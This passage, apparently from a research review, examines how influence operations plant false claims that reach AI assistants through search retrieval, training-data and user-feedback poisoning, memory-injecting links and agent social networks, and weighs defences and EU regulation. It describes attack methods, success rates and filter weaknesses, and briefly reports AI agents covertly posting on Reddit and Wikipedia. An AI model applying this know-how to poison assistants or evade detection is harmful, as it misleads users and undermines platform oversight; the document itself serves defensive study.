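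Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so searching the model's answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones.

Tian and Rizoiu then tested the number and the wording separately. Passages that described "arrests for arson" produced the arson claim in 58% of responses, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages with the number 183 but accurate legal wording never produced it. A campaign could therefore plant a misleading account made almost entirely of correct figures, similar to Bittman's advice that disinformation needs a core of checkable truth.

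The false posts made up 1.76% of the study's training tokens, over a thousand times the lowest rate Graf and colleagues tested. Results also varied a lot between the study's three repeated runs. The study is therefore better evidence about what kind of material a model retains than about how much an operator would have to plant.

Tian and Rizoiu also found that a model's answer to a direct question is a poor guide to its behaviour on other tasks. They trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 96 to 100% of cases. The models then played a game in which a fixed rule used their yes-or-no answers about groups of cities to pick one city. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on the true capitals.

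Training on the truth afterwards did not always repair the damage. When the false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models gave the right capital when asked directly, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The second case is closer to a campaign on the open web, where planted comments rarely remove the accurate pages.

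### Feedback from users

An operator might also influence a model's training without publishing anything, because some developers update their assistants using users' ratings of answers, such as a thumbs-up.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who can only write prompts and rate answers. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a good rating when it picks the false one. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from this user and the rest were ordinary feedback.

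The effect was strong in multiple-choice tests. A 7-billion-parameter model chose a false claim about an invented animal up to 65% of the time after training, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. As in the backdoor studies, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Training on 100 of them produced a rate of 73% even when they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones.

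When the researchers instead asked about the animal or the financial news without offering choices, the model kept to its original answers, even with 2,000 poisoned examples. With 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The attack worked much better on code, where the model wrote an insecure version in 60% of open-ended tasks after the standard 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

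The gap between multiple-choice and open answers is also a reason for caution about the brand experiments, because Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two fixed answers and did not count what the models wrote. Such comparisons can also understate how often a model writes the false answer. Tian and Rizoiu found cases where a model gave the true answer a higher probability but still wrote the false one.

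An operator can poison feedback without a community, a search ranking or a crawler, but the method works only if the company trains on the ratings and keeps the poisoned ones. Hillel and colleagues used simulated user logs and models with freely available weights, and could not test the safeguards that commercial developers apply to feedback.

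## Which steps of the campaign still work when models do not share?

A campaign aimed at an AI assistant still has to find out which sources the assistant draws on and plant text in them. It needs false identities and standing in a community only as far as they help it get past moderators, win votes and rank well in search. Emotional appeal loses most of its purpose, and an assistant does not pass posts on to friends as a community member might.

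| Step | Aimed at people | Aimed at live search | Aimed at training data | Still needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the community | Shows what members care about and whom they trust | Shows which pages the system returns | Matters little, since the operator can't tell which pages will get through | For search, but the object of study is the system's sources |
| Build a credible identity | Gives members a reason to believe the claim | Gets an account past a site's entry rules | Same, and many sites have no such rules | Only where a site requires it |
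| Take part until accepted | Brings followers and trust | May keep a comment online and move it up the page | May keep a comment online until a crawler arrives | Partly |
| Plant material that fits | Makes members want to pass it on | Has to match the question | Has to be on a page that passes the filters | Planting yes, emotional fit hardly |
| Let members spread it | Can supply most of the audience | Adds pages and apparent support | Adds copies | No, but it can help |

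### Study, identity and standing

IRA staff studied groups of Americans, but a campaign aimed at live search would study a system's sources, because a planted comment has no effect unless the assistant receives it. In the Cornell simulation, Zhang and colleagues identified these sources from the agents' search records, without needing to know anything about the people who wrote in the threads. Most of the user-generated pages that came up repeatedly for Co-STORM or STORM did so for only one of the two, so what they learned about one agent applied only partly to the other.

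The study step matters much less for training data because the operator relies on volume. Propaganda aimed at people also depends on wide distribution, but Graf and colleagues expect that the sites and content may differ when the targets are crawlers and models.

The planted sentence in the Cornell snippet test had no user name, profile or posting history, and the agents still repeated the invented name. A persona's home town and career history, which the IRA worked so hard to create, would have added nothing. Posing as a news outlet might still help, because the models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured governments and newspapers over social media users.

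An account's standing in a community affects whether its text stays online and where it appears. Secondary Infektion's new accounts had no karma, so many subreddits rejected their posts before anyone could read them. By default, Co-STORM checks only the first part of a long page, so a comment at the bottom of a thread may never reach the model unless votes from other members move it up. Standing would therefore raise exposure in the Cornell formula, but nothing in the results suggests that it would also make a model more likely to repeat the text after receiving it.

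How much standing a campaign needs depends on the site. Zhang and colleagues cite research which found that highly organised Reddit communities moderate themselves much more than other communities do, and that some of those other communities consistently upvote dubious sources. They also describe a single editor on Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade.

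### Planting and fit

Among people, the fit between a claim and its audience affects how far the claim spreads. In the model in *An "Opinion Reproduction Number" for Infodemics in a Bounded-Confidence Content-Spreading Process* (2024), whether people share content depends on how close it is to their own opinions. The average number of new shares per share is the average number of contacts multiplied by a term for how receptive those contacts are. An operator who can't give people more contacts can still increase sharing by choosing material that more of them will accept.

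An assistant has no followers to forward the claim to, so text written to provoke anger or pride would achieve nothing. The text has to match the user's question instead. Wan and colleagues found that relevance to the question influenced models far more than tone or references did.

Making a claim plausible still helps somewhat. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 540 invented claims on small groups of AI agents. In each group, one agent promoted a claim and five others judged it. The agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a simulated web, and any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it. Among four Qwen models, average acceptance fell from 98% for highly plausible claims, such as a pop group adding a member, to 82% for impossible ones. Acceptance was also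 98% for claims about commerce but 72% for claims about mathematics. Even impossible claims were usually accepted when the agents could find articles supporting them.

Emotional fit with the community still has one minor use. Human members can vote a comment down or report it to a moderator, so text they find agreeable may stay up longer, even though the model that eventually processes it is not part of the community.

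### What sharing adds

Suppose that each post reaches 40 new people and that 2% of them post the claim themselves. Each post then leads to 0.8 further posts on average. This average is called R, the reproduction number, a term borrowed from the study of epidemics. If an operator plants s posts and R is below 1, the total is:

Posts = s + sR + sR² + sR³ + ... = s / (1 − R)

With 100 planted posts and an R of 0.8, members write 80 posts in response, then 64 in response to those, then about 51, and so on. The total approaches 500 (100 / 0.2), including 400 written by members. If R is above 1, the formula no longer applies, because each round can be larger than the last until there are no new people for the claim to reach.

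An R of 0.8 is a generous assumption. In *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, Watts, Peretti and Frumin calculated R for several online campaigns of the mid-2000s that made it easy for people to tell their friends. A laundry detergent promotion had an R of 0.041, a gun control petition 0.583 and a hurricane relief campaign 0.769. The relief campaign grew from 7,064 people to 30,608. None of the campaigns reached an R of 1, though all had large organisations behind them.

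Goel, Watts and Goldstein, in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012), found even less spreading. They tracked a paid phone service, an online game, three other products, and news stories and videos on Twitter. Each person who adopted independently led to an average of 1.1 to 1.4 adopters, including that person. That is an R of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, at which 100 planted posts would become 110 to 140. In every case, at least 94% of adopters either adopted independently or were one step away from someone who did.

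Multiplying the Cornell formula by the number of questions gives an assistant's total mentions:

Mentions = questions × exposure × mention given exposure

At STORM's rates in the Cornell snippet test, 10,000 questions would produce about 3,700 mentions (10,000 × 0.762 × 0.486). This requires only one altered page per topic, and no mention leads to another. If people asked 100 such questions a day, the page would produce about 37 mentions a day while the assistant kept finding it. If moderators deleted the page after ten days and the search index updated at once, the total would be about 370.

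The 500 posts and the 3,700 answers aren't directly comparable, because a post may have many readers or none, while an answer usually has one. The comparison is still useful for showing how each total grows. In the sharing model, doubling the number of planted posts doubles the total. In the assistant model, the total can't exceed the number of questions, and extra planted pages can only bring the mention rate closer to 100%.

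Deleting the original post does not remove the 400 that members have already written, but removing the page from search stops assistants from mentioning the claim, unless copies exist elsewhere or a model has trained on the text.

Each formula is greatly simplified. The sharing model assumes that every post has the same chance of prompting others, but in the hurricane relief campaign the ratio between successive steps ranged from 0.19 to 0.99. It also leaves out that members of a community tend to know the same people, so later posts reach fewer newcomers. Gomez, Junior and Rodriguez (2023) found in *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* that models of this type fit the early stages of Twitter cascades but omit network structure, correlations and loops.

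An average R also describes broadcasts poorly. The four largest cascades that Goel and colleagues observed were only a few steps deep, and in two of them almost everyone had followed a single user with a huge audience. A planted story would similarly grow in one jump if a celebrity or a newspaper picked it up.

People can also discourage others from sharing falsehoods. In a second version of their model, Gomez and colleagues assumed that someone who recognises a falsehood declines to share it and also persuades the sender to stop, which drastically reduced the spread. The users who debunked the IRA's fabricated police video played a similar role.

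The assistant model leaves out moderators, delays in search indexing and changes in ranking. It applies one rate to every question, although the Cornell rates varied widely by topic. It also assumes that answers have no effect on what other people write or what other systems later read.

### Votes, replies and copies

Community members can raise both rates in the assistant formula, so they may still help a campaign even if they forward nothing to the assistant. Their votes may help a whole thread rank in search, as well as moving a comment up within it, but the planting experiments didn't vary votes, so the size of the effect is unknown. For training data, votes now matter mainly because they can affect which examples some developers use to build quality filters.

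Replies can add apparent agreement or objections to the same page, though an assistant that reads only a snippet of the thread may miss the objections. Yu and colleagues tested something comparable by letting agents publish articles when they rejected a claim or were unsure, not only when they accepted it. Average acceptance fell only from 84.4% to 80.4%. The agents who accepted the claim still outnumbered the doubters, and the promoter kept publishing, so this is a weak test of what a well-informed reply could do.

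Of the campaign's steps, copying a claim across outlets has the best experimental evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether language models accept claims about invented people when given reports from invented news outlets. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. Two locally run models accepted far more false claims when the number of reports and outlets rose from one to three, though the rate did not rise steadily after that. A note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one wire story had no effect on these two models.

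Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, treating identical reports differently from reworded ones and taking into account the note about their common source. Gemini Flash accepted 93% of false claims from a single report, so copies could add little. Copying therefore seems to help a campaign most against models that are neither very credulous nor very careful. This could also explain part of the earlier disagreement between Schuster and colleagues, who found that exact copies persuaded models, and Chen and colleagues, who found that only apparently independent sources did.

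People make the same mistake. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites research on the "illusion of consensus", in which people treat several reports that share a source as separate confirmations.

On the open web, nobody labels five blog posts as coming from one planted comment. Organic spreaders tend to put a claim into their own words and post it on different sites, so their copies look independent even to a model that discounts exact duplicates. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* doesn't establish that any model can tell such copies from independent reporting, because the experimenters supplied the information about sources.

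This is the best reason to think the social method still has value. An operator could write several versions under different names, but a real member would post from a real account, and a real publication's version would benefit from its search ranking. Starbird and colleagues relay accounts of Soviet-era operations in which a single sensational article was often enough to interest other outlets. An assistant could find each of those later articles, and each would look like independent confirmation.

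Combining the two formulas gives an estimate of the gain. Suppose members' copies turn one planted page into three, which requires an R of about 0.67. In the Cornell snippet test, altering three pages instead of one raised STORM's overall mention rate from 37.1% to 45.8%. At those rates, 10,000 questions would give about 4,600 mentions instead of 3,700, so tripling the pages would produce only about a quarter more mentions.

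The real gain could be smaller, because the researchers altered the three pages that STORM retrieved most often, while members post copies wherever they happen to be. It could also be larger on subjects where the first page is rarely retrieved. In the supplement test, the planted text reached Co-STORM for only 21.5% of questions, so extra pages had much more room to increase exposure.

Members might also increase the number of questions. Someone who reads about an unfamiliar compound on a forum may ask an assistant about it by name, and if the name is invented, the assistant can only find pages that mention it. Neither formula includes this effect, and the Cornell experiments didn't measure it.

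### When AI answers return to the web

Assistants don't forward what they read, but people and other programs can publish their answers. For a planted claim to spread this way, an assistant has to repeat it, a person or program has to publish the answer, a search engine or crawler has to collect the new page, and that page has to change another answer.

Cases such as the scam phone numbers show that assistants repeat planted claims. AI text also often ends up on public sites. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of English Wikipedia articles contain AI-generated text, along with anecdotal reports of AI agents covertly contributing to Reddit and Wikipedia. But this evidence is about AI text in general and doesn't show a planted claim moving from an assistant's answer to a new page.

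The hot dog ranking comes closest to a complete loop outside the laboratory, if Germain is right that coverage of his claim helped him keep the title. But that coverage began when Germain, a journalist, exposed his own experiment, which is an unusual reason for an AI answer to spread.

Evidence that republished AI text can change later answers comes from simulations. In one, *Spiral of Silence*, researchers repeatedly added AI-written answers to a searchable collection, and those answers could displace human-written material in the search rankings (described in Liu 2026, *When Generated Information Returns*). A claim planted in one of those answers might therefore gain prominence without any human liking or sharing it.

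Liu then tested what happens when AI writers read one another's articles. Four models wrote short news articles about twelve facts over five rounds. Their source material always included copies of a correct account and three times as many copies of a false one. From the third round, one group of writers also received the articles from the previous round, while the comparison group received more of the original material in that space.

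In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles by writers who had received earlier AI articles and in 85 of 96 by the others. But the first group endorsed it in 14 articles, compared with 22 for the others. The writers increasingly attributed it to other people. One false claim placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington. When writers received earlier AI articles, all eight final articles mentioned Houston without endorsing or rejecting that location.

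An article that reports a planted claim cautiously can spread it as effectively as one that states it as fact. If an assistant writes that "some users report better results" with a supplement, another system can repeat the claim from that sentence, even though the first assistant did not vouch for the supplement.

The simulation is weaker evidence that such loops amplify claims. The false claim already appeared in 89% of the comparison group's articles, because the outside material kept supplying it. Six of the seven additional articles containing it came from one model, Kimi K2.6. In the twelve main test cases, the next writers repeated the claim about as often when Liu removed the false details from some of the returned articles. Most of the repetition seems to have come from the outside material rather than the loop.

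A loop of AI answers would have its own reproduction number, R. If each mention leads to p new pages and each new page produces q further mentions, R is p × q. Suppose, using invented rates, that one mention in 1,000 leads to a new page and each page produces 100 mentions. R would be 0.1, and the 3,700 mentions would become about 4,100 (3,700 / 0.9). The loop could sustain itself only if R reached 1. Liu's experiment doesn't estimate p or q, because it gave the returned articles directly to the writers.

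The loop through training is even more speculative. Schroeder and colleagues warn of it in their article on AI swarms but do not measure it. AI-written articles would face the same filters and competition as any other planted text.

### Agents that post for themselves

An AI agent with its own account can read a claim and post it for others, which a chatbot cannot do. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with topic forums, posts and comment threads, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted more than two million registered agents, which can also vote for one another's contributions. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

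Organic spreaders could in principle exist on such a site, but early research found little sustained conversation there. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises a comparison in which nearly all active agents became connected within a day but seemed mainly to broadcast, returning one another's attention far less than users of Reddit and Bluesky do. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* concludes that the site is either a thin imitation of human social media or a form of social behaviour that looks very different from ours.

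An operator might gain little from spending months making friends on such a network. But claims can still spread when reciprocity is low, since an agent can repeat a post without replying to its author.

It is also hard to tell which posts the agents wrote without human direction. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes a network without human users. However, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. People could therefore have helped spread a claim that appeared to pass from agent to agent. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), which studied how moods spread on Moltbook, recommends controlled simulations that vary the agents' instructions, models and memory.

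Yu and colleagues ran such a simulation, though it concerned factual claims. When asked without messages or search results, the ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the invented claims. After ten rounds in a group with one promoter, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. On average, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 35%, Claude Opus 5 40%, GPT-5.5 50% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 88%. In these tests, the promoter and its audience used the same model. In a smaller test with a weak promoter, Claude Opus 5 accepted 10% of the claims and GPT-5.5 accepted 31%.

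These results look like social contagion, but most of the effect came from search. Yu and colleagues switched the channels on and off for one small model, Qwen3-8B:

- With web search alone, the agents accepted 85.0% of the claims.
- With conversation alone, they accepted 27.5%.
- With search, conversation and private notes together, they accepted 84.4%.

Even the 27.5% may largely measure the promoter's persuasion rather than the claim passing from agent to agent, because every agent in that test received messages directly from the promoter. Other versions of the experiment arranged the agents in a tree or in two separate communities, where many never heard from the promoter directly. Acceptance barely changed for most models, presumably because all the agents could still find the same articles.

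The agents that accepted a claim and published articles about it were the nearest equivalent of organic spreaders. When Yu and colleagues stopped them from publishing, acceptance fell only from 84.4% to 83.1%, so the promoter's own articles were enough to sustain it. In a separate test, one fabricated article among ten search results produced 88% acceptance, and five or more produced at least 98%.

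However, sharing could add very little in this experiment because a promoter's article was easy to find from the start. The entities were invented, so no other page mentioned them, and the agents used the claim itself as their search query. On the open web, a planted page might never reach the top results, so articles by convinced agents could matter more. The experiment is good evidence that agents can spread claims without human help, but it provides little evidence about how much their sharing adds when other pages compete with the claim.

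A claim may also persist among agents after its promoter has left. Yu and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on this. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents could retain misinformation and pass it on even though none of them was trying to deceive the others. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), false testimony could persist among honest agents after the deceiver had left.

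Yu and colleagues found the same when they removed the promoter halfway through. Over the next five rounds, acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility in the two models they tested. But they left the promoter's articles online and kept the agents' notes. Deleting the articles as well would have tested whether the agents' own memories and posts could sustain a claim after its source had disappeared from search.

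## What keeps planted text out, and at what cost?

Blocking every site where visitors can post would keep planted comments away from an assistant, but it would also remove the advice real people post there. Less drastic defences let more planted text through, and researchers have measured only a few of these defences.

### On the platform

Moderators have the first chance to remove planted text, and a comment they delete before a search engine or crawler collects it never reaches an assistant. But they can rarely be sure who is posting. TechSpot reports that r/Biohackers banned all new standalone posts about peptides and hormones and confined the subjects to weekly threads. The ban also stopped members with honest questions from starting their own threads.

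Zhang and colleagues think operators may have to keep reposting in heavily moderated communities, while text on small forums and personal blogs may last longer, but they didn't measure either effect. 404 Media questions whether volunteer moderators and editors can keep protecting their communities, given that companies such as RedRover advertise brand placements on Reddit.

Limits on new accounts, such as the karma rules that stopped many of Secondary Infektion's posts, make each attempt take more work, though a patient operator can build up karma first. For ordinary websites, Graf and colleagues suggest requiring an account, limiting how fast visitors can post and flagging repetitive comments. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could have a large effect. If the change stopped operators from posting on any WordPress page, the chance of getting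 text into the training data through a random crawled page would fall from 0.13% to about 0.02% (0.13 × 0.15). This is the best case, because it assumes that no operator registers an account and that comments on other systems survive filtering as often as those on WordPress. These restrictions would also burden newcomers and people who want to comment once without registering.

Platforms also look for coordination. According to Schroeder and colleagues, detection methods generally search for accounts that behave so similarly that they are unlikely to be acting independently. For example, fifty accounts that post the same link within a minute of one another, day after day, are unlikely to be doing so by chance, even if each post looks harmless.

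AI personas weaken this signal because each can have its own realistic portrait, use a community's slang and post at irregular times. Schroeder and colleagues propose detectors that run continuously and also look for accounts whose opinions shift together. They suggest that platforms test these detectors against simulated swarms before elections, but they give no detection rates. Sincere activists also coordinate, as the PJNET network did with its own posting tools, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that platforms will inevitably mistake some genuine users for bots. Requiring proof that an account belongs to a human would exclude some of the millions of people without formal identity documents, and operators could still hijack verified accounts.

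A single planted comment gives these detectors almost nothing to find, because there is no second account to compare with the one that posted it. Fake upvotes would leave a trace, but the attack in the Cornell simulation didn't need them. An operator who publishes on a separate website doesn't need an account on the platform. The imitation local news network did leave signs of coordination, but they were in domain records that a forum's moderators have no reason to check.

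A campaign aimed at training data needs thousands of comments, which should make it easier to detect. But if the operator spreads them over thousands of blogs, each owner sees only one. A spam filter shared by many sites would have a better chance of detecting the pattern.

### Before the assistant answers

Zhang and colleagues tested defences that act when the agent chooses its sources, when it receives their text, and after it has written its report.

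The researchers tested blocking by running Co-STORM on all 176 questions with and without access to eight large sites that carry user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Blocking stops the attack on those sites completely, because comments posted there can't reach the agent. Co-STORM did not run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and the average report shrank from 547 words to 514.

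A language model then graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average grade fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26. A separate measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

Blocking causes almost no loss on these measures, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the measures miss the main loss. They say the grade mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes up its material, and the measure of variety doesn't fully capture informal, first-person accounts. This is plausible, since a report on cancelling an internet contract could read just as well without the experiences of people who had tried it, but be less useful. However, the experiment didn't measure that loss, so the abstract's claim that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports" goes beyond the evidence. A better test would ask people with the problem which report helped them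 more.

The result also comes from one agent. OmniThink retrieves fewer than half as many pages as Co-STORM, so losing some of them might harm its output more. A fixed list of eight sites misses smaller forums and hacked websites. It would not have stopped the hot dog ranking or the imitation local news, because the people behind them published on their own sites.

A developer can instead block the addresses of a known network of such sites. DFRLab points out that this works at the retrieval stage, since the assistant can skip a blocked site whenever it searches. Little is lost if the site has nothing else to offer, but blocking fails when the same text appears at a new address, and it can't remove one comment from Reddit without removing the rest.

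An assistant could also search only trusted sites. According to an article in Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT relies heavily on searches restricted to particular sites. The article's author infers from these searches that OpenAI is partly trying to reduce spam, but OpenAI has not announced this. The benefit would depend on the choice of sites, since a search restricted to one subreddit could help someone who had planted a comment there.

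### Filters that look for planted text

A more precise filter would keep the forum and discard only the planted text. One common method measures perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts a passage. It works against some older attacks, in which a computer optimised strings of characters to fool the retrieval system and produced garbled text.

Filtering out odd-looking text fails to stop planted recommendations because they are fluent. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 genuine snippets from user-generated pages with 300 of similar length that contained planted text. On their GPT-2 perplexity measure, where a lower score means smoother text, the planted snippets averaged 3.29 and the genuine ones 3.51. Such a filter would therefore tend to discard genuine text with slang and typing errors while keeping the planted text.

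Reversing the filter to discard the smoothest text would not help much either. In the researchers' tests, three such methods scored 0.615, 0.650 and 0.675 on AUROC, a measure of how well a method separates planted from genuine snippets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.675, a method given one random snippet of each kind would rank them correctly about two times in three. Planted comments are presumably a small minority on most forums, so nearly everything such a filter discarded would be genuine.

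An assistant could instead ask a language model to judge each search result, which adds one model call per result. Screening every result would increase the number of calls by 33 to 61%, depending on the agent, while screening only user-generated pages would add 7 to 11%. Zhang and colleagues treat the increase in calls as an increase in cost, but judging a 25-word snippet should be cheaper than writing part of a report. More importantly, they did not measure how accurately a model would screen the results.

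They considered training a small, cheap classifier to separate planted comments from genuine ones, but found no labelled dataset to train it on. The classifier would also lag behind operators as they changed their methods, and it would mistakenly remove some real users' advice that named a product. An assistant that is suspicious of planted text seems to make similar mistakes. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the Claude model that resisted every planted product also rejected most of the genuine agent tools.

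In their last test, the Cornell researchers looked for manipulation in finished reports. For every successful attack, they compared the report with one the same agent wrote for the same question without planted text. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, Co-STORM's pairs averaged 0.857, while pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged 0.723. The other two agents showed the same pattern. An invented restaurant changes a sentence or two, so the report as a whole still looks normal.

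This is a fairly weak test of the idea because the clean pairs answered different questions within a topic, which makes them less alike to begin with. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. A real assistant would also have no guaranteed clean report to compare with. Checking whether a recommended name depends on a single page might work better than comparing whole reports, but it would penalise small businesses that few people have written about.

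None of these filters would catch instructions that bypass web search. Microsoft (2026) reports numerous real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories through links that fill in a prompt when a user clicks them. Its example is a hidden instruction to recommend a particular cloud provider. This method needs no community or search ranking, but it affects only people who click the link, while a planted comment can reach anyone whose question leads the assistant to the page.

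### Before training

Blocking a website doesn't help once a model has trained on its text. Fine-tuning weakened the brand preferences in Graf's experiments, so DFRLab's statement that full retraining is then the only fix is too strong for that case. But developers can't rely on fine-tuning to work for every claim.

Existing filters assess whole pages, so they remove most planted comments without detecting that they were planted. Better protection would have to assess comments separately from the pages around them, or by something other than writing quality.

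| Defence | How it works | Tested against planted text? | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate handling of comments | The developer removes comments or filters them separately from the main text | No | Useful discussion |
| Provenance | The developer gives less weight to pages where people can post without an account | No | Good articles on those pages |
| Comparison of snapshots | The developer flags pages that have gained comments since an earlier crawl | No | Active discussions, which gain comments all the time |
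| Audits of public crawls | Researchers search the archive for known influence operations | Partly: DFRLab found such pages but did not test their removal | Little, if the whole site is propaganda |
| Rewriting | A language model rewrites web text before training | Yes: 65.3% of planted product claims survived | The original wording, and some of the detail |

The first three are proposals by Graf and colleagues. Some extraction programs can already leave comments out, but none of these studies measured how much worse a model would be without comments. The loss might be small for a news site, where the article is the main content, but larger for a forum, where comments are most of the page. Filtering comments separately would preserve more, but the planted ones read well enough to pass a quality check, so the filter would need other information, such as a comment's age.

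Judging pages by their provenance has a similar problem. Downweighting every page that lets visitors post without an account would penalise many useful blogs with open comments.

Comparing snapshots would work best if developers used it to delay new comments rather than to reject every changed page. They could keep only comments still present in a later crawl, which would give moderators time to delete the planted ones. This resembles the proposal to hold back recent Wikipedia edits from snapshots. The model would miss some recent information, and the delay would not help on a site that nobody moderates.

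DFRLab's audit shows that outsiders can search a public crawl for known operations. Removing a propaganda site's pages is simple once they have been found. DFRLab thinks such audits matter most for smaller developers and those who release open models, because they rely more on public archives and are less likely to filter them rigorously.

But auditors have to know what they are looking for. A comment planted on a genuine page has no suspicious address, and most of the copied Chinese state material that Waight and colleagues found was outside known government and news sites. Filtering out pages with copied passages would catch more, but it would also remove articles that quote propaganda to criticise it.

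### Reliable material for data voids

Unlike the other defences, publishing reliable information gives an assistant something better to retrieve. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with reputable news organisations to cover neglected subjects before poor sources dominate them. They also call for more support for journalism and academic research.

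They also propose that search engines show a warning when a search finds little reliable material, and pass that warning on to any assistant using the results. Some search engines already show people such banners, but inconsistently. A warning is cheaper than commissioning an article and could work on a subject that nobody has had time to investigate. But it might also make users distrust accurate pages on obscure subjects because few other pages exist.

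Alyukov and colleagues did not test these remedies, and the hot dog hoax gives mixed evidence about them. Google's AI stopped repeating the ranking after the BBC exposed it, but the coverage may have helped keep the claim in another chatbot's answers. A correction probably works best if it clearly states what is true and doesn't just repeat the claim, though this case alone can't establish that.

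No one can fill every void in advance. Journalists can write about a real supplement that has little research behind it, but not about a compound that an operator hasn't invented yet. Covering obscure claims also takes reporters away from subjects that more people care about. Alyukov and colleagues think users seldom encounter this sort of disinformation under normal conditions. They suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on what people ask assistants, which would help to decide which voids are worth filling.

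Alyukov and colleagues also recommend teaching users how assistants find and combine sources. People who learn only to distrust an answer may look for confirmation on worse websites, so the researchers want the lessons to include practical guidance on checking claims.

### Company rules

Google's spam policies prohibit attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search engine. The company clarified this on 15 May 2026, but PPC Land (2026) notes that the change added no new rules. The policies cover many of the methods used in the cases above, including spam comments, sites that republish or automatically alter other people's articles, and fake customer support pages. Google looks for violations with automated systems and some human review, and can lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results.

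These penalties work better against a network of fake sites than against a planted comment. Google can remove an imitation newspaper with little harm to anyone else, but removing a forum thread because of one comment would also hide the genuine replies. Google acted against at least one of the imitation local news sites, which may have helped keep the network out of its AI answers, but it does not publish what share of planted text its systems catch.

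Microsoft revised its Bing guidelines in February 2026. They now cover its Copilot assistant as well as ordinary search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that the section on artificial language now includes text written to trigger citations or AI responses, and that a new section covers attempts to interfere with the language models.

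The same guidelines recognise generative engine optimization as a normal activity. They advise website owners to state facts directly, keep each page to one subject and put essential information near the top. An honest publisher and a covert seller can both follow this advice, so a page's format won't reveal which of them wrote it.

OpenAI says it takes steps to detect, disrupt and expose low-credibility sources and suspected covert influence, according to PPC Land. Google told *The Wall Street Journal*, PPC Land's source, that its AI search features rely on ranking systems it developed over years of fighting spam, and that Gemini's models also use filtering and other quality checks.

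After the Demos study of Russian propaganda in chatbots, Mistral told Euronews that it continually invests in detection and prevention. It also said that the study tested the raw model rather than its finished product, which has built-in reasoning and scans the context. Euronews also cited an unnamed source familiar with Anthropic, who said that the company has a team working against foreign influence operations and that Claude presents a wide range of perspectives. Presenting several perspectives is sensible when experts disagree, but it can backfire when a story is invented, as when chatbots treated Pravda's claims as one side of a dispute.

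These statements describe the companies' efforts to keep planted text out, but not how much of it they stop or how many genuine sources they lose in the process.

### European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act may make some of this visible. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit as a very large online platform. Both had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027 they must meet additional duties, including assessing and reducing risks to elections and public security.

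These duties will therefore apply both to a forum where people plant text and to an assistant that reads it. The Act also requires such companies to consider how deliberate manipulation of their services contributes to the risks. It doesn't set a maximum rate of planted claims in answers or require an assistant to block every unreliable source.

The designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The legal position of its chat function, which often answers without searching, is less settled. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that chat could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI has to assess. They also think the assessment should consider how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and they mention training data as one influence on the quality of its answers. If regulators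 accept this reading, the law could cover planted text that enters an assistant through either search results or training data.

OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data for studying these risks. Other researchers will have a right to data publicly accessible through ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using vetted access to investigate how Google's AI Overviews affect news sites. Similar access to ChatGPT's search records would let researchers measure exposure directly instead of inferring it from citations, although it isn't clear that OpenAI would have to release those records.

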